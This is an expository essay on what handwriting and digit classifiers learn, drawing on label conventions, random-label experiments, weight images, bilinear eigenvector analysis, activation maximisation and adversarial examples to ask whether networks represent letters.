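EMNIST Letters puts a and A in the same class. If a one-layer network starts with all its weights at zero and its first training image is a handwritten a, the update adds 25/26 of that image, times the step size, to the weights for the shared class. EMNIST Balanced puts a and A in separate classes, so there the update subtracts 1/47 of the same image, times the step size, from the weights for A. The difference comes from the labels, since the pixels are identical.

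Merging capital and small letters also makes the task easier. Cohen and colleagues gave the same type of network the letters from the 47-class collection, which form 37 classes, using as many images as in EMNIST Letters. With 10,000 hidden units, it reached 75.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.15 per cent with 26 classes. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because calling a small g a capital G counts as an error with 37 classes but not with 26. After checking some of the original forms, the researchers concluded that many of the case errors came from people's inconsistent handwriting rather than wrong labels.

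The higher score doesn't show whether the network found something that A and a share or only joined them at the output.

### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the labels don't group images in a meaningful way. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and gave each of the 50,000 training images a random label. A convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights still learned the assigned label for every training image, but it labelled only 9.78 per cent of new photographs correctly, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image, and it labelled 85.75 per cent of the new ones correctly.

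The researchers did not have to adjust the training settings for the random labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, another network matched 95.20 per cent of the random training labels. Networks also fitted labels for images made of random pixels. None of these images showed characters, but a letter classifier like Nouri's also has far more weights than training images, so matching the training labels would not show that it had learned anything the a's have in common.

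Success on new images is better evidence, but it doesn't require anything like a stored letter. Zhang and colleagues also classified MNIST digits with a method that has no learned hidden layer. It measures how similar a new image is to every training image and adds up the similarities, weighted so that the method labels all the training images correctly. It misread only 1.2 per cent of the test digits. Weighted comparison with stored examples is therefore enough to classify digits well, at least when the new images resemble the old ones.

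Later work has clarified the random-label result but not settled what it means. In classical learning theory, a method that can fit only a limited range of patterns will do about as well on new data as on its training data. The random-label experiment rules out this explanation for these networks' success, because they can fit almost anything. Many researchers now say that training favours the simplest solution that fits. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new data, and that calling a solution simple involves a substantial unstated assumption. If they are right, one can't argue that a network must have found the essence of the letter a because that would be the simplest way to fit the labels.

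In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on randomly labelled photographs and then on different photographs, with either real or random labels. The first round of training often made the second faster, even after the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size. With some settings it made the second slower, because the later layers had become too specialised.

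They attribute the benefit to the first layer, whose weights had aligned with the main ways in which small patches of the images vary. The weights also aligned this way when the network was trained with real labels, probably because a patch of 3 by 3 pixels contains almost no information about what the whole picture shows. So if the first layer of a letter classifier contains patterns like strokes and edges, they may reflect how ink lies on paper in general and have little to do with the labels.

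Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, distinguished the two kinds of learning without looking inside the networks. They trained 20 networks on the same photographs with the same random labels, but from different random starts. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they became more and more confident while disagreeing with one another. Another 20 networks, trained on the true labels, mostly agreed on new images as well. So the random-label networks were not all applying a shared rule, such as copying the label of the most similar training image. If independently trained letter classifiers agree on new a's, that is evidence that they group the images by something training reliably finds in them. This may not be the letter as a reader knows it, since a consistent shortcut would also produce agreement.

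Memorising and learning a general pattern can also happen in the same network. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ImageNet with the correct labels only. Alongside its usual output, they attached an extra layer and trained it to predict a randomly assigned label for each training image from the last hidden activations, without affecting the rest of the network. It predicted about 70 per cent of these labels correctly. The extra layer failed when attached to an untrained network, so it relied on detail that the network had acquired in training.

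If letter classifiers behave in the same way, the hidden activity for an a will contain information about that particular a as well as about its class. A network can represent the letter without discarding this extra detail, which is harmful in some cases but not others. When Becker and colleagues penalised the network for keeping it, accuracy on new ImageNet photographs rose by 1.5 percentage points, but a different network on a smaller dataset got worse.

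### Letter names are conventions for people too

Someone might accept this but object that people also learn letters from arbitrary labels. No child could work out from its shape that a is called "a", or that A is the same letter. Children learn this from adults, much as the network learns it from the class numbers in EMNIST. If arbitrary labels prevent a network from representing letters, they should also prevent a reader from representing them.

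The objection holds for the names, and also for the grouping of A with a, a convention that both the child and the network have to learn from others. So arbitrary labels are no reason to deny that a network represents letters.

A reader's convention for naming letters is connected to much more than a list of images. If a child learned the names of a and b the wrong way round, the mistake would show as soon as the child tried to spell a word aloud or recite the alphabet, and other people would correct it. A classifier with the same two entries swapped in its label mapping would print the wrong letters indefinitely, and nothing in its weights would conflict with the error. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The class that contains A and a meets this condition because people write, read and talk about that letter, whereas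 a class of randomly chosen photographs does not, even if a network has learned every member. The two classes differ partly in their images and partly in what people do with letters, but the network receives only the images.

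## What pictures of the trained weights show

Whatever a network has learned from its labels must be in its weights. Most weights are hard to visualize, but those that connect a unit directly to the pixels have the same layout as the image. A unit connected to every pixel of a 28 by 28 image has 784 weights, and drawing each one as a grey square in the position of its pixel produces a weight image.

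### How to read a weight image

scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a worked example from a widely used programming library, does this in a few lines of code. It trains a network with one hidden layer of 40 units, which reaches 95.3 per cent on test digits, and folds the weights of 16 of those units into squares. Low weights come out dark and high weights bright. All 16 pictures share one scale, and any weight beyond half of the most extreme value comes out fully black or white, so that fainter structure is visible.

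In a picture of a unit's weights, bright areas show where ink raises the unit's weighted sum, and dark areas show where ink lowers it. The picture is easy to misread because ink is dark in a scan. A weight of zero appears mid-grey only if the scale extends equally far above and below zero.

A weight can be near zero for several reasons. In the example with L, T and I, one pixel had a weight of zero because it was blank in all three letters, and another because it was filled in all three. Weights on pixels that are always blank keep their small random starting values, so the corners of a weight image may look speckled.

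The pictures of output units' weights are also ambiguous, because only the differences between classes affect the answers. In a one-layer digit classifier, adding the same picture, even a drawing of a house, to the weights of all ten classes would not change any probability.

### One blurred picture per class

ml4a, an online guide to machine learning, trains a digit classifier with no hidden layer and draws the weights of its ten output units. They look like blurry versions of the ten digits. The picture for 0 is a pale ring with a dark centre.

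The picture for 0 shows how 0 differs from the other nine digits, so it would change if 0 were compared with a different set of classes. Its centre is dark because the weights there are low. Other digits tend to have ink in that spot, so ink there is evidence against a 0. The guide remarks that the pictures look almost like averages of the images in each class, but an average of many 0s would have a neutral centre, because the middle of a 0 is blank.

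ml4a calls the pictures templates and takes them as a hint that networks form representations of the things they are trained on. It is certainly striking that a recognisable 0 appears when nobody drew one. But part of the explanation is that MNIST digits are all centred and about the same size, so the same pixels have ink in most 0s. When the guide trains the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs, the pictures are mostly shapeless patches of colour. Those for airplanes and ships are blue around the edges, because such photographs tend to show sky or water there.

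Training settings also affect how the pictures look. Another scikit-learn example trains a one-layer digit classifier with a penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes about 75 per cent of them to exactly zero. The documentation describes the result as easier to interpret, but the test score is only 82.5 per cent, well below what the same kind of network reaches with a weaker penalty.

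### Two networks with the same score

In that example the more readable network was also less accurate, so the two differed in more than appearance. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*. They trained two networks on MNIST, each with 784 inputs connected directly to 10 outputs. The network trained with ordinary cross-entropy got 92.50 per cent of the test digits right, and the one trained with what they call harmonic loss got 92.49 per cent, a difference of one image in 10,000.

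The pictures were very different. The harmonic network's weights look like the digits themselves, and most weights near the edge of the image are almost exactly zero. The cross-entropy network's weights don't look interpretable to Baek and colleagues, and many weights at the edge are well away from zero. (ml4a saw blurry digits in pictures of the same kind, so some of this depends on the viewer and the training.)

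The difference comes from how each network turns weights into a score. Instead of a weighted sum, a harmonic output unit computes the distance between the image and its weights, treating both as lists of 784 numbers:

dₖ = √((w₁ − x₁)² + (w₂ − x₂)² + … + (w₇₈₄ − x₇₈₄)²)

The probability of class k is then 1/dₖⁿ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes, where n is a fixed number that sets how strongly the nearest class dominates. The error depends on the labelled class's probability in the same way as before. To lower the error, training has to move each class's weights towards the images in that class.

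When the training images are the L and T on the three-by-three grid, the harmonic error reaches zero only if L's weights are exactly the image of L, with 1 on its five inked pixels and 0 elsewhere. Under cross-entropy, the top of L's stem and the middle of its foot got a weight of zero because T has ink there too. The harmonic weights are 1 at both pixels, although neither helps to tell L from T.

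Algebra shows that the look of the weights is only weakly linked to the answers. The squared distance between image and weights equals the sum of the squared pixels, minus twice the ordinary weighted sum, plus the sum of the squared weights. The sum of the squared pixels is the same for every class, so the nearest class is also the one that scores highest in an ordinary one-layer network with the same digit-like weights and a suitable bias for each class. Adding the same drawing of a house to that ordinary network's weights for all ten classes would make them look less like digits but leave every answer unchanged.

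A network can therefore recognise digits without having pictures of digits in its weights. Cohen and colleagues' letter classifier with random first-layer weights is a more extreme case.

A clear picture of a digit also doesn't show that a unit stands for that digit's class, because such pictures can appear when a network is trained without class labels. *Kernel similarity matching with Hebbian neural networks* (2022) describes a network trained only by comparing images with one another, so that images that are similar by a chosen measure produce similar activity. With one setting of that measure, the pictures of the weights are complicated mixtures of digits. With a higher setting, clear digits begin to appear, and with a still higher one, nearly all the pictures look like whole digits.

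At least in the harmonic network, the picture has a definite function, because the network compares every new image with it. The 1998 LeNet did something similar with hand-made drawings of characters, but training produced the harmonic network's pictures. Baek and colleagues tested this only on digits and judged the pictures by eye.

### The first hidden layer

In a network with a hidden layer, each picture of pixel weights no longer corresponds to a single class. In a one-layer network, each set of pixel weights affects only one logit. A hidden unit's weights can affect all of them, so its picture need not resemble a particular digit. People often expect to see parts of digits, such as short edges in the first hidden layer that later layers combine into loops and strokes.

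3Blue1Brown's lesson introduced its network with this expectation and then checked it. The weight images of the 16 units in the first hidden layer look "almost random", with some loose blobs towards the middle and no clear edges. The network still reads most new digits correctly. It also labels an image of random noise as a 5, as confidently as it would a real 5.

ml4a reports something closer to the expected parts. It adds a single hidden layer of ten units to its digit classifier, and describes some of the weight images as pseudo-digits and others as half loops, diagonal lines and holes. It also follows the connections from these units to the outputs. The output for 0 has positive weights from hidden units whose pictures are bright around the rim and negative weights from units with bright centres. For 1 it is nearly the reverse.

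These two networks differ in the number of hidden layers and units, and probably in training, so it is hard to say why one looks more orderly. Neither source measures how edge-like or loop-like its pictures are, and a viewer looking for a half loop can easily see one in a blotch. According to scikit-learn, longer training would make the weights in its example look much smoother, so blotchy weights may just be a result of stopping training early.

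The rule for updating weights explains part of the blotchiness. After plain training, a first-layer hidden unit's weights, like an output unit's, are their starting values plus a weighted mixture of training images. If the mixture is small compared with the starting values, the picture will look like noise even though training has completely changed the network's answers. Subtracting the starting values, if they had been saved, would make the learned part visible.

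Skycak offers a similar explanation in *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment*. Skycak trained a digit network with two hidden layers of 64 units and found that a typical image strongly activated about three units and mildly activated another ten. The weight images nevertheless looked like random shading. Digits are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of grey squares, so training has to correct only how the weights respond to digits. Their response to everything else can stay much as it was at the start, which may also be why the network can classify random noise as a 5.

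### What excites a unit is not what its weights look like

Skycak then tried another way of drawing the same units. For each unit, the program averaged all the images in the dataset, counting images more heavily if they activated the unit more. The units' weights look like noise, but the averages looked much more like what Skycak had expected the network to respond to.

Neuroscientists have met this problem in brain recordings. A classifier that reads brain activity has a weight for each measurement, but a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that the activity of interest occurs where the measurement was taken. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong part of the brain. In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal plus a disturbance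 such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second sensor's weight is as large as the first's, although the second sensor records none of the signal.

The same can happen with two pixels. Suppose pixel 1 lies on the right-hand stroke of a handwritten a, and pixel 2 lies where a heavy pen leaves some ink whichever letter is written. The stroke adds 0.5 to pixel 1, and a heavy pen adds 0.5 to both pixels.

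| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 1 minus pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, light pen | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a, heavy pen | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| o, light pen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o, heavy pen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Pixel 1 alone can't separate the letters, because a value of 0.5 could be a lightly written a or a heavily written o. The difference between the two pixels separates them perfectly. In the weight image of a unit that computes this difference, pixel 1 is bright and pixel 2 is equally dark. But the average a and the average o have the same amount of ink at pixel 2, so someone who saw only the weight image might wrongly conclude that a's tend to be blank there.

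Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, and distinguish it from a pattern, which shows where the signal appears in the data. For a single unit that computes a weighted sum, they prove that the pattern's value at each pixel is proportional to the covariance of that pixel with the unit's output. This covariance is the average, over all images, of the output's difference from its mean multiplied by the pixel's difference from its mean. In the table, it is positive for pixel 1 and zero for pixel 2.

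So the pattern is an activity-weighted average of the images with the overall average subtracted. It has the same shape as the weight image if the pixels are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. Handwriting doesn't meet these conditions. A pen stroke is several pixels wide and continues in one direction, so ink on one pixel makes ink on its neighbours much more likely. Weight images and averages should therefore differ in almost any character classifier, and the difference doesn't mean that either is wrong.

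A weakness of Skycak's averages is that they would look something like digits even if a hidden unit's weights were purely random, because they are made from images of digits. Subtracting the overall average, as the covariance does, removes what all the images share, but the remainder still comes from the dataset. A clear letter a in an average may therefore come entirely from the handwriting in the dataset. An average can show which images excite a unit, while the weights show how the unit distinguishes those images from others.

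### Beyond the first layer

Weights in later layers do not correspond to pixels. Each unit in the second hidden layer of the 3Blue1Brown network has 16 weights, one for each unit in the layer below. Those 16 units are in no particular order, so any shapes in a 4 by 4 picture of the weights would be meaningless.

Convolutional networks keep some spatial layout, but in a form that is harder to interpret. A second-layer unit with a 3 by 3 window on 32 maps from the layer below has 288 weights in 32 small grids, and each grid makes sense only to someone who knows what its map responds to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the task to working out what a computer program does from its machine instructions, which requires finding out what each stored value stands for. They name the units provisionally using feature visualisation, which makes pictures of what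 a unit responds to, so the names are only as reliable as those pictures.

Another approach is to multiply the weights along each path from a pixel to a later unit and add up the products. This gives one number per pixel, and together the numbers form a picture. Skycak did this for the second hidden layer and the outputs, and again got what looked like noise. The method ignores the step between layers that sets negative values to zero, which can make the picture badly wrong.

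Suppose one hidden unit computes max(0, left − right) for two neighbouring pixels and another computes max(0, right − left). A unit in the next layer that adds the two responds whenever one pixel is darker than the other, so it detects an edge in either direction. Multiplying through the weights gives (left − right) + (right − left), which is zero, so the picture is blank even though the unit responds strongly to half the strokes in a handwriting dataset. Voss and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in InceptionV1, a network trained on photographs. Some of its units detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture in both directions, and the multiplied weights make it look as though fine texture had no effect on these units.

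### Bilinear networks

Each hidden unit in a bilinear network computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together, instead of cutting a sum off at zero. Researchers can then trace the whole calculation back from a class to the pixels. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), the digit classifier turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, applies one bilinear layer, and computes ten logits from the result.

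Multiplying two weighted sums produces products of pairs of inputs, so each logit is a sum over all pairs, with a coefficient for each pair. For one class, such as 5, these coefficients form a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each input. The matrix contains everything the network uses to compute the logit for 5, but it is far too large to read directly.

A two-pixel case shows how to simplify it. Suppose the score is 4pq, where p and q are the ink on two pixels, so that the score is high only when both have ink. The same score can be written as

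4pq = (p + q)² − (p − q)²

Each bracket is a weighted sum whose weights can be drawn as a picture. Both pixels are positive in the first picture, while the second has one positive pixel and one negative. The square of the first sum adds to the score, and the square of the second subtracts from it.

Every matrix of this kind has such a breakdown, and linear algebra supplies a standard way of finding it. The pictures are the matrix's eigenvectors, and each has a number called an eigenvalue that gives its strength and sign:

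score for 5 = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Here v₁·x is the sum of the inputs x weighted by the first eigenvector, and λ₁ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. A match raises the score for 5 if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. Because v₁·x is squared, an image can match either the positive or the negative areas of the picture, but equal matches to both cancel. To draw an eigenvector, Pearce and colleagues convert it back to pixels with the weights from the network's first step.

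The matrix for 5 has 512 eigenvectors, but only a few have eigenvalues large enough to matter. The two strongest positive ones respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5, at slightly different heights. The next two respond to the bottom part of the digit. The negative ones are harder to interpret, but mostly show features that would make the digit something else, such as an upward curve at the top right where a 5 has its horizontal stroke. For a badly drawn 5 in the test set, the positive eigenvectors gave the classes 5, 6 and 8 about equal support. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 much less than the scores for 6 and 8.

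The class for 5 therefore has several partial pictures, some of strokes that belong to a 5 and others of strokes that belong to competing digits. For other digits, some eigenvectors do resemble the whole digit. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. When the researchers trained networks of the same size from different random starts, the strongest eigenvectors had a similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical apart from overall strength. Like the clusters in NETtalk, these pictures are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

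The researchers also tried the method on a network whose rule they already knew. The network had to answer "true" if an image was close to one particular handwritten 1 or to the photographic negative of that image. The strongest eigenvector was a picture of that 1 and was enough to do the task. This is good evidence that the method can find a stored picture when there is one.

Even so, a picture of a single eigenvector can give the wrong idea of what the network counts as a particular digit. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) examined the strongest positive eigenvector for the digit 1. The three images that activated it most were all 4s. The strongest negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels the first one's response to 4s.

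Without noise in training, the strongest eigenvectors have large values on scattered pixels near the edge, where digits rarely have ink. Adding random noise to the training images removed these specks and made the pictures look more like digits. A plausible reason is that large weights on rarely used pixels would let the noise disturb the score, so training keeps those weights small. In the earlier paper, adding noise between the layers as well as to the input also raised accuracy on new digits from 98.05 to 98.34 per cent.

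The specks marked pixels that the network used. Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors of a network trained without noise to make a faint pattern, confined to edge pixels that had ink in fewer than 1 per cent of images. When they added it to images of other digits, the network misread many of them as the digit the researchers had chosen. Cleaning the specks out of the picture by hand would therefore have hidden part of how the network worked.

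The later paper is inconsistent about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors per class. According to the main text, more noise reduces the number, but measurements in an appendix show an increase. The appendix gives weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks all weights during training, as the cause of the reduction. The measurements are probably more reliable, and if they are right, noise makes each picture cleaner but spreads the digit over more pictures.

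With a second bilinear layer, each eigenvector breaks down into a further set, so the number of pictures grows exponentially with depth. The earlier paper carried out this breakdown for two layers. The network's positive evidence for a 6 included sharp lines specific to that digit, while vague 6-like shapes counted against it. The researchers suggest this helps the network reject other digits that resemble a 6. However, most character classifiers are not bilinear, and the exact breakdown doesn't work on a network that sets negative sums to zero.

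### Pictures from networks trained on letters

All the weight images so far come from digits, and there are far fewer for letters. In *Letters of the Alphabet*, Beyenne (2022) trained a network on the 26 capital letters, each drawn on a 9 by 9 grid of filled and empty squares. The network has 81 inputs, six hidden units and 26 outputs. Beyenne drew the weights of each hidden unit as a heatmap, with red where ink raises the unit's activation and yellow where it lowers it, and listed the letters that activate each unit.

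The heatmaps mostly show bars. The third unit's heatmap has a vertical bar on the left, horizontal bars at the top and middle, and a short bar at the upper right. Together they roughly form a P, and the unit responds to P and R. Another unit responds to T, V, W, X, M, N and Z, and another to every letter except I, T, X and Y. No unit responds to just one letter, so the code in the hidden layer is distributed.

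The lists also contain only 12 different combinations of active units for the 26 letters, so knowing which units are active often isn't enough to identify the letter. A, H, J and K all activate only the fifth unit, and C, D, G, O and Q share another combination. If the network does distinguish A from H, it must use differences in how strongly the units respond, which the lists leave out. Beyenne set out to interpret the hidden units, not to build a successful classifier, and doesn't report how many letters the network identifies correctly.

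In a second experiment, Beyenne grouped letters of similar shape, such as A with H and V with W, and trained the network to name the group. (The text gives nine groups, but the table lists ten.) Beyenne calls these groups natural feature sets, but the network did not discover them, because Beyenne chose them and supplied them as labels. Adding 10 per cent noise to the input did not improve the heatmaps, although Beyenne expected it to and it did so in the bilinear networks.

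The larger limitation is that the study uses only one tidy drawing of each letter. A bar that appears in a picture of the weights could be a feature of the letter P in general or only of that drawing. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the network is never given another P, in upper or lower case.

*HWNet v2* (2018) describes a network trained on whole words of real handwriting. The network's first layer has 64 sets of weights, each 3 by 3 pixels, and pictures of them resemble detectors for edges at different angles. That fits what Maennel and colleagues found in networks trained on photographs. A window of nine pixels is too small to contain a letter, so the absence of letters from these pictures is not evidence about the later layers.

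Published weight images for networks trained on EMNIST are hard to find, and there may be none. Making them would take little work, because Cohen and colleagues kept MNIST's image format. A one-layer classifier trained on EMNIST Letters would have one weight image for both A and a, and would have to add up evidence for the two shapes pixel by pixel. That image would probably be blurrier than the one for C, whose two forms differ mainly in size. A bilinear network could have separate eigenvectors for A and a within the same class. Plotting the eigenvectors would show whether the network keeps the two shapes separate until it adds up the class score.

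## What images built to excite an output show

Multiplying the weights along every path from a pixel to an output can give a badly wrong picture, because it ignores the step that sets negative sums to zero. A program can avoid this problem by leaving the trained network unchanged and searching for an image that makes the output for the letter *a* as high as possible. This is called activation maximisation, a common kind of feature visualisation. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) traces the idea to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a 2009 report by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues.

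### The procedure

Activation maximisation changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. The program starts with a 28 by 28 grid of random greys and runs it through the letter classifier to get the logit for the letter a. Backpropagation then calculates how much slightly more ink in each of the 784 pixels would raise or lower that logit. The program changes every pixel a little to raise the logit, then repeats the process with the new image until the logit stops rising much.

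Without any limit, the program could often raise the logit for ever by making the pixel values larger, and the image would tend to look like static. Most versions therefore subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural. The program tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

logit for a − λ × penalty

Here λ is a fixed number that sets how much the penalty counts. A simple penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values. Other penalties increase when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, which favours smooth strokes.

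Some programs raise the probability of "a" instead of its logit. Softmax also raises this probability when the logits for "o" and "u" fall, so an image built this way may score well because it lacks features that would raise those logits.

### With one layer, the weights come back

In a network with no hidden layer, nobody needs to run the search, because algebra gives the answer. If pixel i has the value xᵢ and the weight wᵢ, and the penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, a slight increase in xᵢ changes the objective at the rate

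wᵢ − 2λxᵢ

At the best image this rate is zero for every pixel, so xᵢ = wᵢ/(2λ). Each pixel is its weight times the same constant, so the picture is the weight image. Fixing the sum of the squared pixel values, as Erhan and colleagues do, gives the same image except for its overall strength. They use this result to show that their method agrees with the older practice of drawing the weights of first-layer units.

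In the network that told L from T on a three-by-three grid, the weights for L were ½ on pixels 4, 7 and 9, −½ on pixels 2, 3 and 5, and zero elsewhere. With the sum of squared pixel values fixed at 5, as in the real L, the image that most excites the L output has values of about 0.91 on pixels 4, 7 and 9 and −0.91 on pixels 2, 3 and 5. Nobody could write this image, because ink can't have a negative value, but the network gives it a probability of 0.996 of being an L, compared with 0.95 for the real L.

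Limiting the pixels to values between 0 and 1 removes the negative ink, but then no single image is best. A best image must have full ink on pixels 4, 7 and 9 and none on 2, 3 and 5, but pixels 1, 6 and 8 can take any value in that range because their weights are zero. Eight black-and-white images therefore tie, each with a probability of 0.95. They include the L, a U, and an image with just the short bar and the separate dot. The search would favor the L only if a penalty were added.

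### Pseudo-digits without labels

Erhan and colleagues ran the search on deeper networks trained on 2.5 million stretched and bent variants of MNIST's handwritten digits. They started from random greys and, after each step, rescaled the image so that its sum of squared pixel values matched that of an average digit. They let pixel values go outside the normal range because restricting them gave worse pictures.

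The paper describes some of the pictures for units in the third hidden layer as looking like "pseudo-digits". For each unit, most of the nine random starts led to roughly the same picture. When the picture built for one unit was fed back into the network, it mostly excited that unit and not its neighbours.

The networks in these experiments were trained without labels. One kind learned to model the images themselves, and the other learned to restore images that the researchers had corrupted. A pseudo-digit in a hidden unit therefore shows that digit-like patterns are common in the training images, not that the unit stands for a class. Erhan and colleagues add that networks trained with labels behave similarly, but they report this in one sentence and don't show the pictures.

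Searches from different random starts settled on the same picture for digits and for photograph patches 12 pixels square, but not for patches 20 pixels square. The researchers suspected that the method had worked so well on MNIST because the digits are simple.

### Static that passes for a digit

If an output unit responded only to things that look like a 5, an image with a very high score for 5 should look like one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested this on a version of LeNet that misread only 0.94 per cent of test digits. Their search, which didn't use backpropagation, started with random grids, altered some pixels at random, and kept the image with the highest probability so far for each digit. Within 50 rounds, every run had found images for all ten digits that look like static to a person but that the network labelled with a probability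 of at least 99.99 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, so they tried again with images that a formula computes from each pixel's position, which produces strokes, symmetry and repetition. These images also reached 99.99 per cent confidence, and people still couldn't read them as digits. Images for 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and images for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The same features appeared in 50 other runs. The researchers' explanation is that the search only has to produce what separates a digit from its rivals, not everything a digit normally has. The bar and dot that pass for an L on the three-by-three grid are a small example.

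Some of this was specific to one network. The researchers trained two digit networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and built 300 images for each. On average, the other network gave 46 per cent of these images the same label, compared with about 10 per cent if the two networks had nothing in common. For 27 per cent of the images, both networks' probabilities were above 99 per cent.

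The obvious remedy is to add the static to the training set. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class for fooling images, retrained the network, made new fooling images for it, and repeated this for 15 rounds. By the end a quarter of the training images were fooling images, but the search still found new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99 per cent probability. The remedy worked much better on a network trained on photographs, where one round cut the median probability of the fooling images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The researchers suspect that images made by formula are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Letters on a blank background are presumably more like digits than photographs in this respect, but the experiment didn't include them.

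Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that a classifier estimates the probability of each label given the pixels, but not how likely those pixels are to occur. Its output therefore doesn't show whether an image is unlike any digit, and the region of possible images that it assigns to 5 can be vastly larger than the region that real 5s occupy. 3Blue1Brown gives a similar explanation for why the small network classifies random noise as a 5. Every training image was a clean, centred digit, and the training error never rewarded an uncertain answer.

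The network can still read handwriting, because its output for 5 picks out real 5s and static doesn't turn up in the boxes of a form. But a high output for a digit doesn't show that the image resembles the digit. A picture built to excite the output for "a" is evidence about which images make that output high, and those images may be far from any "a" that anyone has written.

### Changing the answer without changing the letter

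The search can also start from a real character. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a different label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They called the results adversarial examples and found one for every image and network they tried.

The table gives some of their MNIST results. The change is the amount needed to make the network wrong on every image, measured as the root mean square over the pixels and averaged over the training set.

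| Network | Error on normal test digits | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer, weak penalty on weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| No hidden layer, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| No hidden layer, very strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

A change of 0.058 is about 15 of the 255 steps between blank paper and full ink, and a handwritten digit is still easy to read after it. The two deeper networks needed changes of about the same size as the weakly penalised network with no hidden layer, one slightly smaller and one slightly larger, so depth neither causes the weakness nor removes it.

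Random changes cause far fewer errors than these adversarial changes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than the adversarial changes, caused no errors in either of the deeper networks. Even when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits, a network got 51 per cent of them right.

A one-layer network shows why the direction of the change matters so much. Suppose each of the 784 pixels has weights for the letters "a" and "o" that differ by 0.1, with the weight for "a" higher on some pixels and lower on others. Changing every pixel by 0.06 in whichever direction favours "o" moves the gap between the two logits by 784 × 0.1 × 0.06, or about 4.7 (ignoring the rule that ink can't go below zero). That is enough to overturn a probability of 99 per cent for "a". If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the gap typically moves by about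 0.17.

Skycak describes a cruder version, in which he overlays a correctly classified 7 with the noise-like picture that most excites a unit for 0. This can make the network classify the 7 as a 0.

Adversarial examples built against one network also sometimes fool another. Images that Szegedy and colleagues built against the network with 200 units per layer fooled the one with 100 units 20.3 per cent of the time. In the other direction the figure was only 6.6 per cent.

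These results matter more than the static for the question of what represents a letter. Any reader would still see the altered image of an a as an a, so the output for a should stay high, but it doesn't. Coactivation therefore holds for ordinary handwriting and fails for nearly identical images. Räz (2023) notes in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that adversarial examples may contain patterns that help to predict the class even though people can't see them, so the failure need not come from useless noise that the network learned.

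### Training against the changes

Engineers can build adversarial examples during training and add them to the training images with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this early on with a digit network that had two hidden layers of 100 units each. Its test error fell below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for a network of the same size trained with an ordinary penalty on the weights. They got this improvement only when they also built adversarial versions of the hidden activations and trained the later layers on them.

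This kind of training should also affect the pictures. Suppose an adversary may change any pixel by up to 0.1. A weight on a pixel near the edge that has ink in fewer than 1 per cent of images rarely helps with a real letter, but the adversary can use it on every image. In a one-layer network, the weight helps by at most about 0.01 times its size on average, while the adversary can use it to do harm of 0.1 times its size. This training would therefore push the weight towards zero and clear the specks from the picture, as plain random noise did in Pearce and colleagues' bilinear networks.

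A cleaner picture can still be incomplete. In the network for L and T, the weights at the top of the stem and the middle of the foot would stay at zero however hard anyone trained it against small changes, because ink there doesn't separate the two letters. It would take an experiment to show whether a deeper letter classifier would fill in such gaps.

### How far to trust the pictures

Activation maximisation can easily show something irrelevant. Adding the same drawing of a house to every class's weights in a one-layer network doesn't change the network's answers, but the image that maximises the logit for the letter a becomes the old weight image plus a house. If the house is strong enough, it is all anyone will see in the image for any letter. A simple fix in this case is to maximise the logit for a minus the average of all the logits, which cancels the house.

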